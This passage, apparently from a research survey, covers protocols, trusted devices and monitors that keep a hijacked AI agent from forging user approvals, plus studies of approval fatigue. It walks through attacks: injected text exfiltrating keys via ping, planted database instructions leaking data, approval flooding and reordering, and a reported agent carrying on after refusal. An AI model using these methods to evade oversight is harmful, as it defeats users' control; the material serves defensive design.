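EU Regulation 2018/389 already requires banks to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to use an authentication code specific to both, so that changing either makes the code invalid (chapter on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*). The European Banking Authority explains that this "dynamic linking" applies to electronic payments that a customer initiates remotely.

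The rule also requires banks to protect the integrity of what the payer sees, but it doesn't require a separate device. For a batch of payments, it ties the code to the total and the payees but doesn't mention each payee's share. An agent that pays several bills at once might therefore be able to move money from one payee to another without changing the total.

### What a trusted device must provide

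Breckenridge and colleagues add a fourth party to their model, a "trusted entity". It is honest, the agent cannot control it, and it can store secrets and do cryptography. It could be secure hardware inside the user's computer or a bank branch she visits in person. The simplest case is a *trusted device* she carries.

Owning such a device is not enough, because the agent might still control its links to the user or the bank. A protocol that is both complete and approval-binding exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

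- the device can show the user something that the agent cannot read, or the user can send the device something that the agent cannot forge; and
- the bank can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the bank something that the agent cannot forge.

The link between the device and the user matters. Suppose the agent can read everything the device shows her and forge everything she sends back. It can then run a copy of her, as before, and have the copy answer the device. Even if the device works perfectly, it will follow the copy's answers instead of the user's.

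The link between the device and the bank matters for a similar reason. If the agent can read everything the bank sends to the device and forge everything the device sends back, it can run a copy of the device as well as a copy of the user. The bank then enrols the copy without any involvement from the real device.

To prove that the two conditions are enough, Breckenridge and colleagues built a working protocol for every combination. Either of their two ways to enrol works with either of their two ways to approve. Their proof assumes ideal cryptography, in which nobody can forge a signature or guess a fresh code. In practice, an agent with three attempts at a random six-digit code has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of guessing it, so a device that uses short codes must limit the number of attempts.

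The earlier model by Basin and colleagues treated every link that avoids the compromised computer as secure, and allowed the device and the server to share a key in advance. Breckenridge and colleagues label each link separately and start with no shared keys. Separate labels matter because an agent may be able to read a phone's screen, for instance, without being able to imitate a fingerprint. Starting without shared keys brings enrolment into the analysis, where an agent could register a key of its own.

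Basin and colleagues also found that sending a secret message requires more than sending an authentic one. To send the bank a secret message, the user has to enter it into the trusted device, because the computer can read anything she types on it. If she only needs to prove the message is hers, she can type it into the computer and use the device to check it. A simple device with a display can therefore protect her control over payments even though the platform sees all the details.

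### Approving an $80 bill

Suppose the user has a trusted device with a screen and a keypad, and her bank requires approval for every payment. The protocol uses digital signatures. The device holds a secret *signing key*, and the bank holds the matching verification key, which can check signatures but not create them.

To enrol, the device generates both keys and sends the verification key to the bank over a channel that the agent cannot forge. The user might take the device to a branch, or the device's manufacturer might provide signed evidence that the key came from a genuine device. The bank then stores the verification key with the user's account. If the agent could replace the key in transit, it could register its own key and approve every later payment itself.

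The other method of enrolment relies on secrecy. The bank sends the device a temporary signing key by a channel the agent cannot read, perhaps a sealed letter. The device generates its own pair of keys and signs its verification key with the temporary key. It can safely return the signed verification key through the platform, because the agent cannot sign a substitute without the temporary key.

When the electricity bill arrives, the approval goes like this:

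1. The agent asks the bank to pay $80 to the electricity company. The bank holds the payment and sends a request for approval through the platform.
2. The user reads the request on her computer and, if she agrees, enters the payee and the amount on the device's keypad.
3. The device signs exactly what she entered and sends the signature to the bank through the platform.
4. The bank checks the signature against the verification key and the payment it is holding, finds that everything matches, and pays the $80.

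Now suppose the agent asks the bank to pay $180 to a thief but shows the user a request for $80 to the electricity company. She enters the $80 payment, and the device signs it. The bank rejects the signature because it doesn't match the $180 payment. The agent cannot sign the $180 payment because it doesn't have the signing key.

Typing every payment into the device is tedious, so the device could instead show the payment on its screen and sign it when the user presses a button. The agent must not be able to imitate that screen, because pressing the button signals agreement without specifying the payment. If the agent could make her see "$80 to the electricity company" while the device was about to sign "$180 to the thief", her press would approve the theft. A device with a button but no screen has the same problem, since she has to rely on the platform to show her what she is signing.

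Approval can also work without a trusted keypad or button if the agent cannot read the device's screen. The bank sends the payment request to the device through the platform. The device shows the payment beside a fresh random code and records the pair. If the user agrees, she types the payment and the code into her computer, which passes them back to the device. The device signs the payment only if they match its record.

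The agent never sees the code before the user types it, so it cannot approve the payment on its own. It also cannot use the code for a different payment, because the device has recorded which payment the code belongs to. If the agent puts a false request on the screen, the code it invents will not match the device's records.

### Misread, blocked and reordered approvals

Approval-binding guarantees that the user saw the request and agreed to it, but she may not have understood it. Breckenridge and colleagues leave aside how a service words its requests, whether people interpret them correctly and whether they approve them without reading them.

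A trusted device cannot help a user who judges a payment from false information that reached her by another route. This is a serious gap for the bill-paying agent. Suppose a thief emails a convincing bill with his own account number. The bank's request reads "pay $80 to account 55021", and the user approves it because the number matches the bill. The thief gets the money even though every signature is valid.

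The bank could reduce this risk by checking the payee's name against the account. The payee-verification provisions in the EU's next payments regulation will apply 27 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

Users also make mistakes when they follow a protocol. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) compared people who never err with people who know the steps but sometimes slip, people who know only a few rules (such as typing a password only into a trusted device), and untrained people who may do whatever an attacker tells them. They used an automated tool to analyse several ways of logging in to a server, including some that use a phone. All worked for people who never err, but the tool found many attacks that exploited human mistakes.

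Different ways of approving a payment are probably vulnerable to different mistakes. If the device shows the payment and waits for a button press, a careless user may press without reading. Requiring her to enter the details herself prevents that, but an untrained user might still enter a thief's details if the platform tells her that this will cancel a fraudulent payment.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) uses computability theory to distinguish trivial monitoring from arrangements in which a person takes a single action at the end of a process. In the I-HITL model, the person's only contribution to each request is a yes or no, so a careless yes counts the same as a considered one.

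A request can also be harmless alone but harmful in combination with others. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of how to present such requests, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. Two of the four interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed earlier actions by time and the other organised them around their combined consequences. The two are equivalent for approval-binding, although a user might spot the danger much more easily in one of them.

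The agent can also withhold approvals or change the order in which they arrive. Suppose the bank enforces the user's $200 monthly limit and she needs to pay a $600 heating bill. She approves three requests: to remove the limit, pay the bill and restore the limit. The signatures travel through the platform, so the agent can deliver the first two and withhold the third. It could also deliver the approval to restore the limit first, when it has no effect, and then the other two. Either way, the user would no longer have a limit, even though the bank would have a valid approval for everything it did.

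A bank could prevent this by putting all three steps into one request and carrying out either all of them or none. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such measures to the service, along with preventing *replay*, in which the agent submits the same approval twice. If the signed request contains only "pay $80 to the electricity company", its signature would still be valid next month. The bank can prevent replay by including a unique number in each request and refusing any number it has already seen.

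The service also decides which actions need approval. If the bank asks the user to approve payments but lets the agent change her address or add a new device, the agent may get around the protection. Most services would have to change their software to use such a protocol. To protect files on her own computer, the user would need a separate program, outside the agent's control, that acts as the service and releases the files only with her approval.

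### A user who hands approval to the agent

The user may not always want to keep control of her approvals. She may get tired of them and look for a way to let the agent answer, or she may want to make a payment and later blame the agent for it. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of the guarantee. *Weak* I-HITL holds if the user is honest and doesn't give the agent the means to approve, while *strong* I-HITL holds even if she tries to give it those means.

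A bank often relies on the device's signing key to distinguish the user's device from the agent. The bank needs evidence that a trusted device holds the key, and many manufacturers provide this through *attestation*, a signed statement about where the key came from and how the device protects it. Without that evidence, the bank cannot tell the device from the agent, even if the user is honest.

Some devices let their owner back up the key, for example by writing down a recovery phrase. An honest user keeps the backup to herself, so the weak form allows backups. But a user who wants to delegate could type the phrase into the platform, and the agent could then sign anything. The strong form therefore requires a key that nobody can extract, and attestation that confirms this. It also rules out other ways to delegate, such as registering a second device that the agent controls, mirroring a private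 screen to the platform or turning off a fingerprint check.

The weak form may not be enough even for a user who only wants protection from her own agent, because the agent may try to talk her into helping it. It could tell her that her account is at risk and that she must enter her recovery phrase to save it. The strong form also protects honest users who can be fooled, because they have no phrase to reveal.

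The strong form has disadvantages for her, though. She cannot restore a lost key from a backup, so if she loses the device she has to enrol a new one. It also makes it harder for her to dispute a payment, because the bank can show that she approved the request. That protects the bank against false claims, but it might count against a user who approved something misleading, even though a valid signature is not evidence that she read the request carefully.

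Even the strong form has limits in the physical world. Breckenridge and colleagues assume the agent cannot physically operate the device, but a determined user could build a machine to press the button. She could also give the device to someone else. They note that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent that.

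## Which devices and approval screens can a user rely on?

Banks and other services ask people to approve actions with texted codes, phone apps, small USB keys and card readers. Most of these methods rely on the user's computer not being compromised. Breckenridge and colleagues translated their conditions on communication channels into properties of real products, then worked out which products would let a bank distinguish the user's approval from the agent's.

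### Three properties

A *trusted display* is one on which the agent can't show a false request. A hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, has a trusted display because only the wallet's own software can draw on its screen. A browser window isn't a trusted display, because an agent that controls the computer can copy any page exactly. A text message isn't one either, because sender names are easy to fake.

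A *trusted input* is one that the agent can't operate. Phones have accessibility tools that let one app read the screen and tap or type in another, and phone agents commonly use them, so a tap that an app receives may not come from a person. A button wired to a secure chip is a trusted input because software can't press it. A fingerprint sensor that sends its reading straight to secure hardware is also one, because software can't supply the finger.

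The third property is a signing key that is provably inside the device. The proof is usually a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer's root key. The strong form of the guarantee holds even if the user wants to delegate her approvals, so it also requires proof that nobody can extract the key or let the agent use it.

Breckenridge and colleagues count a property only if the bank can verify it. For example, they treat an excellent phone screen as untrusted if the phone gives the bank no evidence of the screen's quality.

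### How common methods compare

| Method | Display the agent can't fake | Input the agent can't operate | Key that provably stays in the device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed or texted code | No | No | No key | Fails |
| Authenticator app | No | No | No | Fails |
| FIDO2 security key | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Push-approval app | Yes, at best | Yes, with a fingerprint or face check | No proof for the bank | Fails |
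| Bank card reader | Yes | Yes | Bank knows where the key is, but the user can lend it | Weak form |
| Wultra Talisman token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong form |
| Ledger wallet with the Countersign app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong form |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes | Yes | Strong form |

Emailed and texted codes have none of the three properties. The agent may be able to read the code in the user's email or text messages, and even if it can't, the user types the code into the platform.

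An authenticator app calculates a six-digit code from a stored secret and, usually, the time. It doesn't show what the code will approve. During set-up, the service shows the secret as a QR code on the computer screen, so an agent watching the screen can copy the secret and generate valid codes from then on.

A FIDO2 security key, such as a YubiKey, plugs into the computer or taps against it. The agent can't physically touch the device, and the signing key can't leave it. But the device has no display, so the user has to trust the platform's description of what her touch approves.

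Push-approval apps come closer to being reliable. The user's phone shows the request and she confirms it, ideally with a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo Mobile in its strongest configuration and found that its weakness is how the key is enrolled. During set-up the platform displays an activation code, and an agent that reads the code can enrol its own key. A bank could rely on Duo to prevent this, but couldn't check that it does. Many push apps also fall back on texted codes, which an agent can exploit more easily.

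Proving that a person is present isn't enough either. The World app, whose users have had an iris scan to show they are human, normally accepts an ordinary tap as confirmation, and its cryptographic proof doesn't cover the description on the screen.

The bank card reader does better than these more convenient apps. The user inserts her card, enters her PIN and the payment details, and copies the resulting code into the computer. The bank wrote the key into the card, so the bank needs no certificate from a manufacturer. The reader achieves only the weak form because a user who wants to delegate can leave her card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent her PIN. The reader protects an honest user, but only for payments from the bank that issued the card.

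Breckenridge and colleagues identified only three kinds of device, besides their own phone app, that can meet the conditions: card readers, Ledger's hardware wallets and the Talisman, a USB token with its own screen and keypad. Their list isn't exhaustive. Banks and other companies issue the Talisman to their own customers, so users can't choose to adopt one on their own. A Ledger wallet needs a purpose-built app that Ledger doesn't supply.

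### Countersign on phones and wallets

Breckenridge and colleagues built *Countersign*, an open-source prototype, to provide that app and to show that an ordinary phone can also do the job. They tested it on a Google Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. The service has to run matching software, so the user can't adopt Countersign unless her bank does too.

Enrolling an Android phone takes four steps:

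1. The bank sends a random challenge. The app has the phone's secure hardware create a signing key that works only after a fingerprint or similar biometric check.
2. The hardware issues a certificate that traces back to Google's root key. It records where the key is, what check each use requires and which app created it.
3. Google signs a separate verdict on whether the phone runs an unmodified system with recent security patches, and whether the app matches the version in Google's store.
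4. The bank checks that the certificate and the verdict are valid and answer its challenge, then stores the verification key.

When the electricity bill arrives, the app displays the bank's request for $80. It stops other apps from drawing over the screen and checks that nothing covers its window. The user puts her finger on the sensor, and the secure hardware signs the exact text the app displayed. The app sends the signature to the bank with a fresh verdict from Google, and the bank verifies both before it pays. An agent with accessibility permissions on the phone could read the request but couldn't cover it with a false one or supply the fingerprint.

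The weak point is that the secure hardware can verify the fingerprint but not what the screen showed. If an attacker took over the operating system, the phone could display $80 while the hardware signed $180. Google's verdict relies on measurements taken when the phone starts, so the bank might not detect a takeover until the next restart.

Android once had a remedy called Android Protected Confirmation. It displayed the approval request from inside a trusted execution environment, which also signed a record of what it had displayed, so the ordinary operating system could not interfere. Google withdrew it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues want Google to bring it back and Apple to offer an equivalent.

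The iPhone version depends more on the operating system. Apple certifies that a genuine app on a genuine device holds a key, but not that the system is free of tampering. Because Apple's certified keys can't require a face or fingerprint check, Countersign creates a second key that does and uses the certified key to vouch for it. The bank must rely on the app's claim that the second key requires this check. Apple also issues its certificate only once, so a break-in at any time after enrolment could go unnoticed.

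The Ledger version avoids these problems because the wallet is a separate device, and the agent can't run code on it. A secure chip holds the key, and the user confirms by pressing both buttons or holding a finger on the touchscreen, depending on the wallet model.

All three versions depend on the manufacturers' root keys. Anyone who controlled Google's root keys could certify a key that had never been inside a phone. This matters most when the phone's manufacturer also operates the agent, because the user then relies on the same company for the agent and for the check on it.

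Countersign has no key recovery because it aims for the strong form, so a user who loses her phone has to enrol another. Her security therefore also depends on the bank's lost-phone procedure. If an agent could report the phone lost and register a new one with an emailed code, the secure hardware would be useless. The certificates don't prove whose phone it is, so the bank has to establish that separately, for instance by enrolling the phone before the user gives the agent access to her computer.

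### Drawing the request from the action

Countersign limits a hijacked agent to making requests appear on the user's device. Whether the user's signature then protects her depends on how the request is worded. If she signs "send the report to my boss", her signature doesn't stop the email from also going to a hidden recipient.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval must commit to exactly the action that will run, a property it calls *effect binding*. The paper's prototype, Agent Step-Up (ASU), places a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the credentials, so the agent can't act without it.

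When the agent requests an action, the gateway rewrites the request in a fixed format that includes the tool, every recipient and every other detail. Call this description Δ. The gateway stores Δ and computes a short digest of it,

*h* = SHA-256(Δ),

where SHA-256 is a standard function whose output would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of Δ. It then draws an approval card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone without going through the agent. If she agrees, a passkey on the phone (a signing key of the kind that websites use for logins) signs a challenge computed from *h*, the approval's identifier and a fresh random value. The gateway runs the stored Δ once. If the agent resubmits the request with "$80" changed to "$180", the digest no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

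In what Kodathala and colleagues call *trusted rendering*, trusted software draws the approval card from the action itself. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. The card's title lists every recipient, so a blind-copied address can't be buried in the details. In one attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of a harmful command to push it off the screen. The card replaced the blanks with a short marker and flagged the command.

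Many existing systems lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval form in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through once accepted. The standard already directs developers to a different mode for sensitive requests. They also audited software for building agents and found that the action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this.

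They checked ASU's design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol and can prove that none exist within a model of it. It proved that the gateway runs an action only if the user approved that action beforehand, and that each approval works at most once. The first result depends on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
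- Only the owner of the phone can enrol its first passkey.
- The page on the phone shows the card that belongs to the challenge the passkey is signing.

When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The third is needed because a passkey doesn't display what it signs, which also rules out security keys. Countersign addresses this by giving the bank evidence about the app that draws the screen. The two designs could therefore work well together, with ASU's rules covering the card and Countersign's evidence covering the display.

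The proof also assumes that the gateway is honest, so if the platform is hostile, the bank or another outside party would have to run the gateway.

### Language models as approvers

Some platforms let an AI model approve actions in the user's place. Kodathala and colleagues measured the card's effect by showing 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks to 15 such models from nine companies. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description alone, a trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the trusted card alone.

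The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card, from which the worst model caught 90%. When the attack added a hidden blind-copy recipient, all 15 models approved the action from the agent's description and refused it from the card. The description left out the recipient, so the models could not have caught the attack from it. With the card, they did worst on attacks that visibly replaced one plausible detail with another, catching 88%.

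The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of this difference seems to be an accident of the test, which used placeholder text for the contents of messages. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited that text as a problem. Without those, the refusal rate would be about 2%.

It seems safer to leave the agent's explanation off the card. Including it made almost no difference to these models, but it might to a person. In a separate test with simulated approvers and an agent that lied about its actions, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the agent's description. The card cut this to 3% for an approver that compared the card with the task. For an approver that accepted the agent's explanation, the rate stayed at 54% when the card included the explanation and fell to 5% when it didn't.

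A second device made no measurable difference in these experiments, because none of the simulated attackers took over the display on the agent's own machine. An agent that controls the platform could take over that display, so the result is no reason to give up the separate device.

### What happened when banks tied codes to payments

European banks have for years applied a form of effect binding, an EU rule that ties a payment code to the amount and the payee. The rule is part of *strong customer authentication*, for which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires two independent proofs of identity. If a phone handles the authentication, the bank must also guard against the phone being compromised. Its measures must include a separate secure environment for the software and a way to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device.

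A bank may skip the check in several cases. One is a remote payment of up to €30, as long as such payments since the last check stay within €100 in total or five in a row. Another is a payment to anyone on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Changing the list does require authentication, and for a user with an agent, that may be the most important approval, because if she is tricked into adding a thief, the bank may let later payments to him through without asking her.

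In December 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank concluded that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud that the rules targeted, especially for card payments. Fraud in 2024 came to about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, roughly the same rate as before, although the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. These figures cover strong authentication as a whole, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from tying codes to payments.

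Fraudsters have adapted by persuading customers to approve the payments themselves. Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, reports from the same study that such manipulation accounted for more than half of the €2.5 billion in fraudulent credit transfers. The code matches the payment and the customer has seen the correct amount and payee, but she believes a false story about why she is paying. An agent that has read all her mail would be well placed to make up such a story.

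### How carefully people read requests

Users also approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval prompts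 with an automated check.

That automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught six that it missed, so on a sound platform, adding the approval prompt to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the check is part of the platform and fails if the platform is compromised, which is when the user's own approval matters most.

Some users stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents handling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

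Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had meant to set.

Better screens help people too, though apparently less than they help language models. In a study of 80 volunteers reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The rate was 24% when the screen organised the same facts around their combined consequence, but this last improvement is uncertain because the estimated effect ranges from a 20-point reduction to a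 4-point increase. People also took twice as long to decide with this screen as with the conventional prompt (33 seconds against 16).

### Fewer requests, or grouped ones

One response to fatigue is to ask users for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

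| How the agent got permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model decided which actions needed a prompt | 10 | 54% |
| Followed rules the user had set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions. People who set their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But people who were asked about every action still approved 32% of the other unrequested actions.

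Which actions still need approval probably matters more than how many requests the user sees. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who grew more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The numbers depend on assumptions about fatigue, but they show how asking less often can reduce careless approvals while letting other attacks through without any approval.

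A hijacked agent can also cause fatigue deliberately by sending request after request. In another simulation, this flooding succeeded every time when the system didn't limit requests, and 45% to 60% of the time when it did.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that instead replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision about a whole plan. People seem to engage more with plans, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Approving a plan protects the user only if something outside the agent ensures that each later step follows it.

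For the bill-paying agent, a grouped request could be a monthly list of payees and amounts on the trusted device, approved with one signature. The user would make one decision instead of a dozen, and could compare the bills with each other. None of these studies tested whether she would notice a thief's $180 entry among ten genuine bills. The bank could make such an entry easier to notice by asking her separately about any payment to someone she has never paid before.

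## Where can limits on an agent be enforced so that the platform cannot lift them?

An agent is of little use to someone who has to approve every payment. A user would rather set a limit once, such as $200 a month for bills, and let the agent work within it. Some component then has to check each payment against the limit, and the limit protects the user only if the attacker can't tamper with that check.

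She could tell the model about the limit and rely on it to obey. The platform could run a reference monitor that checks each action the agent requests. Her own device could hold the key that payments require and sign only payments within the limit. Or the service, here her bank, could refuse payments above the limit.

| Where the limit sits | Hijacked agent, sound platform | Intruder controls the platform | Hostile operator |
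|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Often holds, without any guarantee | Fails | Fails |
| The platform's reference monitor | Holds if every action passes through it | Fails, unless the monitor runs on a machine the intruder can't reach | Fails |
| A device of the user's | Holds for actions that need the device's key | Holds for the same actions | Holds, unless the operator controls the device's software |
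| The service | Holds for actions at that service | Holds, unless the intruder can change the limit | Holds, unless the operator can change the limit |

The exceptions in the last row matter in practice. In the cryptocurrency experiment by Breckenridge and colleagues, the wallet company enforced the $10 cap, but the agent could remove it with a code sent to the user's mailbox. A bank that enforces a limit should therefore raise it only with approval from a trusted device.

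### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three universities and two other organisations, argues that designers should trust a model no more than an operating system trusts the programs it runs. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the program's permissions rather than trying to judge its intent. The paper proposes checking agents' requests the same way, whether a harmful request comes from planted text, a mistake or the model's own aims.

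One of its principles is *complete mediation*, which means that no action can bypass the monitor. Another is *least privilege*, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. Anthropic's Claude Code once fell short of least privilege. It asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without asking. Text hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it asked `ping` to look up, and the lookup would carry them to the attacker.

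*Information-flow control* restricts where data can go after the agent has read it. A sandbox controls whether the agent may open the mailbox, while flow control labels the data the agent reads there and controls whether any of it may go into, for example, a web request. All eleven real attacks on agents that the paper analyses broke this principle.

It is also difficult to apply, because a model mixes everything it reads. The monitor has to treat each output as depending on every input, so after a few emails everything the agent writes is labeled "private, and influenced by strangers". The monitor must then block most of the agent's work or allow exceptions, and deciding securely who may grant them is an old, unsolved problem.

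A monitor also needs exact rules, but users give loose instructions. "Pay my usual bills, but nothing odd" doesn't say which payees are usual or how large a bill must be to count as odd. A translation of the user's request into a formal policy passes the paper's test if the two agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this fully, because the request is ambiguous. Existing systems typically have a language model write the policy and don't validate the result, so the monitor may rigorously enforce a policy the user didn't mean.

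Bill paying is one of the easier cases because the limits, a list of payees and a monthly cap, are short enough for the user to write herself. The limits for a request like "keep my inbox under control" can't be written that briefly.

In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents' sandboxes blocked direct internet access, but a shared service for downloading software packages would make outside requests on the agents' behalf. This seems to support some critics' objection that a capable agent will escape any confinement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes the incident as a failure of complete mediation, which better engineering could have prevented. That is probably right about this particular flaw, but large systems have many similar indirect routes, and the paper concedes that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on big, general-purpose services.

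### Monitors that run on the platform

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) shows how a monitor can contain an agent that reads strangers' mail while doing a task for the user, such as paying this month's electricity bill. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's main idea is to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

1. A *privileged* model sees her request but not her mail. It writes a short program that finds the latest bill, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
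2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model returns values such as "$80" and "account 55021".
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call.

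An instruction hidden in the bill to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the quarantined model can't send anything and the program contains no forwarding step. But hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a thief's account number. Only the policy can stop that, for instance by refusing any account number that came from an email rather than from the user's own list of payees.

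CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents, and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Researchers have since found gaps in CaMeL, several of them outside the intended scope of the original design.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three connected CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The user asked for a summary to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker had planted text in the database asking for a copy to be sent to an outside email address. The orchestrator correctly treated this text as untrusted data, but then included it in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the orchestrator as its user and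 emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The tests ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so they measured only whether attackers could add or change steps.

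Agents that operate a screen need plans with many branches, because the planner can't predict what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a fake button can steer the agent down a dangerous branch, which the monitor allows because it is already part of the plan.

The monitor itself can have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's tracking of data and offers an interpreter with a formal proof of correctness. *CaMeLoT* adds rules that cover a whole run, and software can check the plan against them before the run starts. For the bill-paying agent, one such rule might forbid paying the same bill twice in a run.

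Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a monitor that covers more of what an agent does. The agent can reach its model, its tools and its stored memory only through three gateways, all of which the monitor controls. The monitor also keeps the agent's signing key, so the agent can't copy it or lend it out. Permissions come from the developer (*S*dev), the operator (*S*ops) and the current context (*S*ctx), and the agent gets only what all three allow:

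*S*eff = *S*dev ∩ *S*ops ∩ *S*ctx.

If the developer allows payments of any size, the operator allows up to $500 and the context allows up to $200, the agent can pay up to $200. When it delegates work to a helper agent, the helper can't receive a permission that the first agent lacks.

AgentKernel also checks what tools do after they start. Before running a tool, it lists the files and network addresses the tool may use. The Linux kernel then enforces this list on the tool and any programs it launches. A malicious tool with an innocent description therefore can't secretly connect to an attacker's server.

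Zou and colleagues state that their design depends on the machine's operating system being sound, the agent having no route around the gateways, and nobody stealing the key of the central registry that certifies agents' identities. The design's properties do not yet have machine-checked proofs. The threat model includes an operator who carelessly grants too many permissions. The intersection rule helps in that case because the operator can't add permissions that the developer never gave.

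These designs contain a hijacked agent far more reliably than training or filters do, but they assume that the platform running them is not compromised. An operator who replaces the monitor could defeat them without the user seeing any difference. With CaMeL, the operator could edit the policy, or tag the thief's account number as if the user had supplied it. With AgentKernel, the operator could run a modified kernel. An optional version of AgentKernel keeps the agent's key in protected hardware, which makes the key hard to copy, but whoever controls the monitor could probably still get the hardware to sign.

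### Enforcement in the network between agents

Tran and colleagues argue that the network is the natural place to enforce limits. A reference monitor beside each agent, called a *sidecar*, can allow a request, remove sensitive details from it, block it or ask a person. A control plane that the agents can't reach writes the rules and distributes them to the sidecars. By default, an agent can't contact anyone. Each task gives it a narrow permission that names the destination, the kind of data and the purpose.

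One precedent is Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller set the rules for the whole network and simple switches enforced them. Such rules work only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point.

Sidecars can check data at every hop, whereas a defence inside one agent cannot track data after the agent passes it on. They could let a medical detail reach a health app but block it from reaching a restaurant-booking service. They also work with agents whose internals nobody can inspect, which matters to a company that uses agents from many suppliers.

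How well the approach survives a compromised platform depends on where the sidecar runs and who owns it. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can switch off a sidecar running there, but the limit still holds if the sidecar runs on separate equipment that controls the agent's only route out. However, an intruder who reaches the control plane, or a hostile operator who owns it, can rewrite the rules for every agent at once.

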